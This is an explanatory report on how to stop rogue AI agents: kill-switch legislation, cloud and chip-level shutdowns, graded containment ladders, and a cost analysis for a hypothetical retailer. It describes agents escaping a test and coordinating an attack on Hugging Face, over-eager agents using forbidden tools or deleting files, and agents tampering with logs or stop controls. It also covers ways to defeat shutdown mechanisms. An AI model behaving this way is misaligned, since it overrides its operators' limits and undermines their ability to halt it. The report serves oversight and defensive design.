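The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on the organisation whose network the agents are on. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, says the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding agents, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. For other companies, the standards would be guidance. The bill creates no government power to order a stop, but it would address the practical problem of finding agents so that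 they can be stopped, which the other bills largely leave alone.

Gottheimer's office announced the bill as introduced on 9 September, but WLRN listed it a week later as not yet formally introduced. WLRN expected little progress before the November elections, and any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse.

### California's emergency power

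California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In May of that year, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies voluntarily committed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This commitment gave no outsider the power to stop a model, although some news reports called it a kill switch.

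Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after the summer's hacking incidents. His executive order of 18 September 2026 gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not require a switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures under study had been in the bill he vetoed.

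The resulting recommendations go further than SB 1047 because they would let the state order a shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also calls for companies to have verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. Developers of large systems would have to show they can do this, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

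Under a proposed law, California could intervene if a company refused to contain a dangerous AI system. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate each case.

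These are recommendations, and California cannot yet give such an order. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign one.

The proposals would have worked very differently in the Hugging Face incident:

| Proposal | Who would decide | Likely effect in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An order to OpenAI, if the escape from a test counted as an incident |
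| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary | A suspension, but only if officials saw an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Emergency Button Act | OpenAI | None until OpenAI recognised the problem |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Hugging Face, on its own network | Perhaps earlier detection, if Hugging Face had adopted the standards |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Probably none, since OpenAI stopped the evaluation itself once it understood |

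None of the government powers would have helped before 20 July, because until then nobody had told the government which company to give an order to. Faster reporting would have helped only after OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### Suspending a cloud account

If a deployer can't or won't stop its agents, its cloud provider may be able to. The provider can shut down the deployer's machines, block their network traffic or suspend the whole account, all without the agents' cooperation or the deployer's passwords.

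The provider usually knows little about what the agents are doing. It can see that the retailer's account runs 40 machines and sends a lot of traffic to a payment service, but a healthy retailer's account looks the same. The provider often has to rely on complaints, such as Hugging Face's request that Modal block OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had no contractual or legal power to order the block.

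Suspending an account also stops everything else in it. If the retailer keeps its website, fraud checks and logs in the same account as its agents, the suspension takes the website offline and interrupts the fraud checks, which should continue after a stop. The retailer can prevent this by giving the agents their own account. It should also ask the provider in advance to preserve the disks of a suspended machine, since investigators may need them.

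Governments have shown more interest in AI companies than in cloud providers. The AI Kill Switch Act could apply to a large cloud company that offers an advanced model as a hosted service. It probably wouldn't apply to a company that only rents out computers, even if that company was the only one able to stop a rogue agent. Perez's proposed authority over infrastructure would fill this gap.

### Chips that need permission to run

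A more drastic idea is to build the stop into the processors. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working without valid software and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to build such a chip, with thousands of small security blocks spread through its circuits so that an attacker can't bypass the off-switch by disabling one of them.

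The authorisation cycle is a dead man's switch built on digital signatures:

1. The chip generates a new random number.
2. Its owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
3. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence containing the number with its secret key.
4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, and checks that the number is the one it generated.
5. The chip runs for a limited period, then needs a new licence.

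The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The authority stops the chip by not signing the next licence, so the owner can't avoid the stop by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

Choosing a licence period involves a trade-off. The next table assumes 100,000 chips that run constantly, renew only when their licences expire, and have evenly spread expiry times.

| Licence period | Longest a chip runs after a refusal | Licences needed per day | Chips stopped by a six-hour failure of the licensing service |
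|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2.4 million | All |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 100,000 | 25% |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 3,300 | 0.8% |

A short period makes the stop faster but makes every data centre depend on the licensing service. Even a one-hour period is slow for stopping an agent. If each of the retailer's 200 agents paid two wrong $60 refunds a minute, they would pay out $1.44 million in that hour.

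A chip also can't distinguish one agent's work from another's. The processors that run the retailer's model may serve thousands of other customers in the same minute, so refusing a licence would cut off those customers too. The authority would first have to find out which chips were running the model, and the model's provider could move the work to other chips unless the refusal also covered those.

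The scheme has other weaknesses. Someone who stole the authority's secret key could license any chip. A chip's owner has physical access to it and can take months to study and attack it, which is why Petrie's design has so many blocks. Chips already in data centres would keep working without a licence, so the scheme would take years to cover most of the world's computing power.

Licensed chips would therefore suit slow, large decisions, such as preventing smuggled processors from training a new model. An operator with a faulty agent would need a faster, narrower way to stop it.

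### Copies of openly released models

Provider-level stops work only if the model runs on the provider's computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. These copies never contact the developer, so they still work if the developer shuts down its website and servers.

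The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. Bengio and colleagues say that the spread of risk after a release is irreversible and that users can remove the model's safeguards fairly easily.

They also estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. This puts a rough limit on what a government gains by shutting down a closed model because of a dangerous capability. If an open model with the same capability appears six months later, the shutdown has given defenders six months to repair the weaknesses the model can exploit.

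A legal duty to maintain a shutdown capability is also hard to apply to openly released models. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban open release. SB 1047 avoided this by limiting its shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the question to the Department of Homeland Security, which must consider how companies make their weights available when it decides which companies and systems to cover.

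Even with closed models, an agent may keep running after it loses its provider. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent program can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch from one company's model to another's, including a model abroad. He concludes that the only way to guarantee a stop is to shut down the whole internet.

Shutting down the internet would not stop an agent that runs an open model on its own computer and works on a local network. An operator can usually make an agent harmless without shutting down the internet by revoking the agent's credentials, whichever model the program switches to. Nguyen's argument therefore applies best to a program that someone has deliberately hidden and that breaks into systems instead of logging in.

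An open model can make it easier for a responsible deployer to stop an agent. A retailer that runs the model on its own machines can halt the model and the agent program and revoke the credentials without waiting for another company. But a criminal can also run agents this way, and no provider can cut them off. The victims then have to rely on their own defences and on whoever controls the computers and networks the criminal uses.

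### Who pays for a mistake

A company that stops its agents usually bears the cost itself, while the harm from letting them continue may fall on others. Suppose a company can halt its agents for a day at a cost of $20,000, and there is a 10% chance that they are about to do $1 million of damage to another business. The expected damage is $100,000, so the company should stop them. But if it never has to pay for the damage, it saves $20,000 by letting them continue.

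In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, CalMatters reports. If he wins, AI companies will have a stronger financial reason to stop their agents early.

Companies may also face claims for stopping too readily. If the model's developer cuts off the retailer because of a false alarm, the retailer may demand compensation for lost sales. Legal immunity would make developers less hesitant but also less careful, and a developer could use safety as an excuse to cut off a competitor. One compromise would protect short stops made in good faith on recorded evidence, but leave the developer liable if it kept the block in place after that evidence had been discredited.

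The AI Kill Switch Act provides no immunity for a company that obeys an order and no compensation for anyone harmed by a mistaken one. The company must notify its customers as far as practicable, but the notice may arrive after their agents have stopped. A hospital whose scheduling agents were stopped would have to bear the cost or try to recover it in court.

### Review and abuse of the power

Both the AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations let an order take effect before a court reviews it. This is reasonable in an emergency, when a week of hearings could make the order come too late. But a mistaken order also does most of its damage before anyone can overturn it.

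California's version has more safeguards for developers than the federal bill. A developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, and officials would have to lift the order when the danger passed. Under the federal bill, a company could ask the department to reconsider and could go to the appeals court, but the order has no end date. The bill also has no provision on whether the court could suspend the order while the challenge is pending.

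Review also depends on evidence, which outsiders lacked in the Fable and Mythos case. The federal bill would require a report to Congress on the finding behind each order, but non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from public-records laws. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full account of a dangerous flaw could help attackers. A judge or an independent evaluator could still examine the evidence in private.

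An official who can shut down a company's main product can also threaten to do so. A government might use the threat to punish a critic or win a concession in an unrelated dispute, and it would easily find an excuse in a definition as broad as "a goal that is not intended". Kennedy's bill avoids this danger by leaving the decision with companies, but nobody can overrule a company that refuses to stop. California's approach seems a better balance because it lets companies act first and requires strong evidence before the state intervenes.

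### The switch as a target

Anyone who gains control of a shutdown switch can use it to do harm. An attacker who breaks into the retailer's control plane could stop all 200 agents on the busiest shopping day and demand money to restart them. A switch at a model provider would be a far more valuable target, because thousands of businesses, including hospitals and power companies, might depend on the same model.

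An attacker might be able to get a model shut down without breaking in, by sending the company a forged government order late on a Friday with a 90-minute deadline. The company needs a way to check such an order within minutes, such as a digital signature or a phone number agreed in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act sets out no procedure for this, although the department could add one in its rules.

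Requiring two people to approve a stop makes misuse harder but delays genuine stops. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any one official's credentials in a year, and each official is unreachable 5% of the time. If the cases are independent:

```
                        one approver    two approvers
attacker can stop it        1%              0.01%
genuine stop delayed        5%              9.75%
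```

The retailer could let any employee acting alone suspend one agent, since a mistake would do little harm, and require two managers to shut down all 200. A third manager who can stand in for either of them would reduce the delay to under 1%, but would also give an attacker another set of credentials to steal.

Attackers may also want the switch to fail, for example so that they can use a company's agents to steal from it. Perez therefore proposes safeguards for when a stop doesn't work, including fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For the retailer, a fallback could simply be a phone number at the payment service that a manager can call to freeze all refunds, even if someone else has taken over the control plane.

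## Proportionate responses compared with blanket shutdowns

A proportionate response matches the scope and strength of an intervention to the severity of the fault. If a retailer runs 200 agents, a blanket shutdown stops all of them, regardless of how many the fault affects. Most published guidance favours proportionate responses, and several works rank the possible interventions from mild to severe.

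### The published ladders

*AGENTSAFE*, a 2025 paper by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM, proposes a four-step "containment ladder" for agents. The operator can limit how often an agent makes particular tool calls, pause the agent, isolate it from sensitive resources or, in critical cases, use a kill switch from which it can't recover. Separate "guardian agents" watch for faults, so the operator doesn't have to rely on what a faulty agent reports about itself.

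All four steps apply to a single agent, so they help the retailer decide how hard to intervene against the agent that is paying wrong refunds, but not when to extend the intervention to the other 199. The order of the steps is also debatable, because isolation is often milder than a pause. An agent without access to the payment service can still answer questions about deliveries, while a paused agent does no work.

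Khan and colleagues also want operators to commit to how quickly and reliably they can stop an agent. In their example, if a hospital agent tries to read records without the patient's consent, the operator must halt it within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. Few of today's controls are that fast. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, can take 35 seconds.

As with the refund checks before a restart, showing that a stop works 99.9% of the time would take about 3,000 successful halts in a row. Khan and colleagues plan to test agents on only 50 to 100 scenarios, and they report no results. A stop that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row (0.97^100 = 0.048).

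The Singapore Consensus sets out a similar series of graded responses, from throttling and pausing through isolation to termination. It also calls for people to be able to redirect an agent mid-task and reverse its actions. Developers would build these controls outside the agent's reasoning, and the company using the agent would set thresholds in proportion to the severity of the anomaly. Whoever controls the computers the agent runs on would be responsible for reversing its effects. The document summarises emerging practice but does not test whether it works.

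Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the strength of the controls on the stakes of an action, whether people can reverse it, and the agent's "affordances". Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. When a monitor detects a failure, it halts the agent or escalates the case to a person. The Singapore Consensus's account of this work adds a third response, letting the agent retry with a revised plan.

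For the retailer, the same symptom can therefore call for different responses. If an agent repeats a delivery lookup 20 times, letting it try another approach is harmless. If it repeats a refund, a retry may pay the customer again, so the monitor should halt the agent. But Partnership on AI also counts sending a message as irreversible, and most of what a customer-service agent does is send messages. The retailer would have to separate routine messages from those that promise money.

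Research on "controllable AI" adds little about how to grade responses. In *Controllable AI*, Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) assume that no AI system deserves trust, so operators must be able to detect a malfunction and then correct it or remove the AI component. Their techniques include rules that override a single decision, fail-safes that reset the model or shut down the system after a defined event, and a "destructive backdoor" for switching an AI off completely. They don't rank these techniques or set conditions for choosing between them.

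Kieseberg and colleagues point out a drawback missing from the ladders: a backdoor strong enough to shut down a hardened system is also a security weakness. They call for experiments and case studies to test how well their techniques work. A follow-up in ERCIM News, *Controllable Artificial Intelligence*, leaves concrete measures and design patterns to future work.

Graded powers are also appearing in law. Goryachev notes on his website that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request measures from providers of general-purpose models, up to restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market.

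These ladders are proposals or summaries of practice, though some individual steps have better support. For example, the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues show that a checkpoint can block one type of action while an agent continues its other work. But the experiments did not measure whether an operator who escalates step by step prevents more harm than one who stops everything immediately.

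### The case for proportion

A blanket shutdown interrupts the work of every healthy agent. If only one of the retailer's 200 agents is faulty, the customers of the other 199 wait unnecessarily. The stop messages in KILLBENCH also disrupted agents doing harmless work. When a government or vendor shuts down a whole model, it disrupts every company that depends on that model. *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI*, by the consultancy Gartner, advises companies to design their systems so that business processes survive the loss of a vendor.

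A milder response can preserve some of the work. Khan and colleagues suggest switching a faulty agent to a read-only or search-only mode and quarantining the tool or data source involved. Their hospital agent could still summarise charts it is authorised to see, but it couldn't make new queries or change data. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that agents lose some functions instead of failing completely, along with automatic cutoffs that keep a fault from spreading.

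People may also be more willing to use a mild control. In Perez's study of AI incidents, a stop was available in most of the cases where nobody stopped a harmful autonomous system. This doesn't show that a gentler stop would have changed the outcome, but an employee who can suspend one agent without much disruption has less reason to wait until she is certain. The retailer can also practise suspending a single agent every week, but it would rarely want to rehearse a full shutdown during business hours.

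Frequent drastic stops may also lead people to work around them, as the security company Check Point argues, according to the Finnish technology site ETN. At the retailer, an employee whose agent halts three times in a morning might move her work to a personal account that the control plane doesn't cover. The next stop would miss that agent.

Check Point distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked from agents that pursue their task too single-mindedly. It wants software to stop a hijacked agent immediately, because people can't react fast enough. It considers the second kind much more common. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it may use a forbidden tool, delete files or fetch data from a source it has no permission to use.

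Check Point proposes "agentic steering" for over-eager agents. Software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, blocks dangerous ones and tries to offer a safe alternative. If an agent can't find a customer's order and plans to search other customers' records, the software could block the search and suggest asking for the order number.

Check Point tested this approach in its own research environment. Steering agents to an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking dangerous actions, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without any protection. However, Check Point sells security products, and ETN gives no figures. The experiment also measured protection against attacks, although the argument for steering is strongest when there is no attacker. The retailer may not know at first which kind of fault it has, and an attacker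 can keep looking for an action that the software wrongly considers safe.

Matt Garman, chief executive of AWS, also wants companies to rely less on drastic stops. In an essay published on 23 November 2026, he compared AI safety to driving, where ordinary brakes and steering protect people on every journey and the emergency brake is a last resort. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* reports that he wants agents to have no more permissions than the person operating them, and often far fewer. He also calls on developers to stress-test their controls and monitor their models continuously.

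Limited permissions make a narrow stop safer, because a faulty agent has fewer ways to do harm elsewhere. But AWS has a commercial interest in this argument. At its conference the following week, it launched products for controlling agents, including a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

Another of Garman's comparisons supports the opposite conclusion. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) quotes him comparing AI models to water, which will find any crack in a foundation. If he is right, 200 agents running the same model may well exploit the same weakness, which could justify stopping all of them. Similarly, although an emergency brake stops only one car, a car maker that discovers a defective part recalls every car that contains it.

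### The case for a total stop

The retailer's agents share a model and an agent program, so a fault in one is evidence about all of them. Suppose one agent starts paying wrong refunds, and the retailer puts the chance of a shared cause at 5%. If the cause is shared, there is a 90% chance that another agent will show the fault within an hour. If it is local, such as a corrupted record in one agent's memory, the chance is 2%. Then a second agent fails:

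```
shared cause, second agent fails   0.05 x 0.90 = 0.045
local cause, second agent fails    0.95 x 0.02 = 0.019
chance that the cause is shared    0.045 / 0.064 = 70%
```

One more faulty agent would raise the estimated chance of a shared cause from 5% to 70%, whereas an hour without another failure would lower it to about 0.5%. But the retailer gets this evidence by letting the other agents run, and if the cause is shared, many of them may be paying wrong refunds by the end of the hour.

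Agents may also coordinate, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. Suspending one agent doesn't remove any keys or code it has already shared with the others. Agents can also act alike without communicating. If a courier's website goes down, 200 agents running the same model may all conclude that their customers' parcels are lost and offer refunds.

Staff often have to choose a response before they know how far a fault extends, as in OpenAI's failed restart in July. Perez argues that people should treat failure as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems such as agentic AI. Tight coupling means that a fault in one part quickly affects others, so an operator may have little time to determine its extent before it spreads further.

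A blanket shutdown requires less knowledge of the fault than a proportionate response, but there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it, so the operator still has to find all the agents and their sub-agents.

### What each choice costs

The retailer can compare its options by estimating the hourly cost of each. The figures below are invented and assume that automatic limits still block most wrong refunds, so the losses are much less than the $1.44 million an hour that 200 unrestricted faulty agents could pay out.

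| Option or outcome | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Suspend one agent | $500 |
| Halt all refunds | $20,000 |
| Stop all 200 agents | $100,000 |
| Damage if the fault is not contained | $200,000 |

Halting refunds costs $19,500 more than suspending one agent. It is worthwhile if the damage it is expected to prevent, which is the chance of a shared fault multiplied by $200,000, exceeds that difference. Stopping everything costs another $80,000, which is worthwhile only if the fault is likely enough to reach beyond refunds:

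```
halt refunds instead of suspending one agent
    $19,500 / $200,000 = 9.75%

stop everything instead of halting refunds
    $80,000 / $200,000 = 40%
```

Halting refunds is therefore the better choice if the chance of a shared fault is above 9.75%. Stopping everything is better than halting refunds if the chance that the fault affects more than refunds is above 40%.

Both calculations assume that the wider stop contains the fault. If halting refunds might not contain it, the 9.75% threshold applies only to shared faults confined to refunds. For example, if there is a 7% chance of a shared fault confined to refunds and a 5% chance of one that reaches beyond them, the total is 12%, but suspending one agent is still cheaper because 7% is below the threshold.

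The next table shows the expected loss from each option as the evidence changes. Each figure combines the loss caused by the stop with the damage it may fail to prevent.

| Evidence | Chance of a shared fault | Chance that it reaches beyond refunds | Suspend one agent | Halt refunds | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent pays wrong refunds | 5% | 1% | $10,500 | $22,000 | $100,000 |
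| A second agent does the same | 70% | 10% | $140,500 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Several agents also change customers' bank details | 95% | 60% | $190,500 | $140,000 | $100,000 |

The best choice differs in every row, so a fixed preference for narrow or wide stops would be expensive. The thresholds also depend heavily on the damage. If the automatic limits failed and the damage rose to $1.44 million an hour, halting refunds would be worthwhile once the chance of a shared fault reached 1.4%, and stopping everything once the chance that the fault extended beyond refunds reached 5.6%.

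A company can also make a wide stop cheaper by making it milder. Suppose switching all 200 agents to read-only mode costs the retailer only $40,000 an hour, because they can still answer questions about deliveries. If this prevents the same damage as a full shutdown, it is better than halting only refunds when the chance that the fault extends beyond refunds is above 10%, compared with 40% for a full shutdown. Read-only mode wouldn't help if the agents were revealing customers' addresses in their replies, because they could still read the addresses and send messages.

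The same costs help explain why people hesitate. If a total stop were the only control, it would be worth using only if the chance of $200,000 in damage exceeded 50%. By this calculation, an employee who put the chance at 30% would be right to let the agents continue. If she could instead contain the fault by halting refunds, acting would be worthwhile at a 10% chance.

Escalating one step at a time can be the most expensive choice. Suppose staff suspend one agent and wait 20 minutes to see whether the wrong refunds stop, then halt refunds and wait another 20 minutes before they stop everything. If neither step slows the damage, the fault has cost about $133,000 before the total stop begins. Shutting down all 200 agents for an hour at the start would have cost $100,000.

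### Halts in stock markets

US stock markets use both narrow and wide halts. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. All trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below its previous close, and again if it falls 13%. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next trading day.

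A 7% fall in the index triggered the market-wide halt on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. On three of those days the index finished lower than it had been when trading stopped, but it never reached the 13% threshold. The pauses may have prevented a worse fall by giving investors time to think, or the falls may have ended for other reasons. These four days can't show which, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

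An approaching trading halt can also speed up a fall in prices, because investors hurry to sell while they still can, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide scheme that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Prices were already under pressure that week, so the scheme may not have caused all of the selling. But with only two percentage points between the thresholds, investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt.

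Similarly, if the retailer's staff know that a third suspended agent will trigger a full shutdown, they may rush through risky work before it happens or avoid reporting the third fault. An attacker who knows the threshold can take as much money as possible before the agents reach it. The retailer could limit these risks by withholding the exact thresholds from the agents and from staff who don't need them.

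A wide halt doesn't have to wait for narrow ones to fail. A stock exchange stops all trading when the index crosses its threshold, whether or not any single share has paused. The retailer's limit on total refunds would work the same way.

The comparison with market halts fails in several ways. A market halt can work because investors use the time to reconsider, while an agent's faulty refund rule is just as wrong after a 15-minute pause. Exchanges can act on one public number, the index, but no single number measures how far an agent's fault has spread. Exchanges can also stop trading on their own systems, whereas an agent may be running on another company's computers. Finally, exchanges use halts to slow the market rather than to repair a fault, since a falling price may be a correct response to bad news.

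### Combining the two approaches

The retailer can use different approaches for different faults. It can start with a wide stop and narrow it as evidence comes in, or start with a narrow stop that software widens automatically.

Restricting every agent first suits faults that could do serious and irreversible harm before anyone understands them. If one of a retailer's 200 agents deletes part of the customer database and nobody knows why, the retailer should immediately make all 200 read-only. Staff can then restore permissions in stages, starting with the actions that would do the least harm if staff were wrong about the cause.

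A brief shutdown of all agents makes sense only if restarting them is cheap. Stopping all 200 agents for ten minutes costs about $16,700 at the hourly rate, compared with $33,300 in uncontained damage over the same period. But if clearing the backlog costs another $20,000, the total rises to $36,700. If staff could find the cause within those ten minutes anyway, the shutdown would cost more than all the damage it could prevent.

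Starting narrow is better when staff can recover most of the losses and the evidence points to one agent. The intervention should widen without waiting for a meeting, so the retailer has to write the conditions in advance:

| What the control plane detects | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| One agent exceeds its refund limit | Suspend that agent |
| A second agent does so within an hour | Halt all refunds |
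| Total refunds exceed the company-wide limit | Halt all refunds, even if no agent has exceeded its own limit |
| Several agents make unauthorised changes outside refunds | Make all 200 agents read-only |
| An agent interferes with logs, credentials or stop controls | Stop all 200 agents and revoke their credentials |

The last row skips the milder steps because an agent that interferes with the controls may make every later step fail. Skipping them will sometimes stop the company over a harmless bug, such as an agent deleting an old log file to free up space. Limiting the agents' permissions beforehand would make such mistakes rarer.

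A product recall could trigger the other automatic rules by mistake. A person who knows about the recall should be able to lift the halt or narrow it to refunds for other products.

A narrow stop also needs a deadline, because the other agents could keep paying wrong refunds if the investigation is inconclusive. The retailer could adapt OpenAI's 30-minute rule so that the control plane halts refunds unless staff show within 30 minutes that the fault is confined to the suspended agent.

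Narrowing a stop should require stronger evidence than widening one. Software can widen a stop on weak evidence, because people can correct a needless halt within minutes. Narrowing a stop is a partial restart, so it needs the same evidence and approval as any other restart. At the retailer, the agents could start answering delivery questions again within minutes, while refunds stayed in the staff queue until the new rule had passed its tests.
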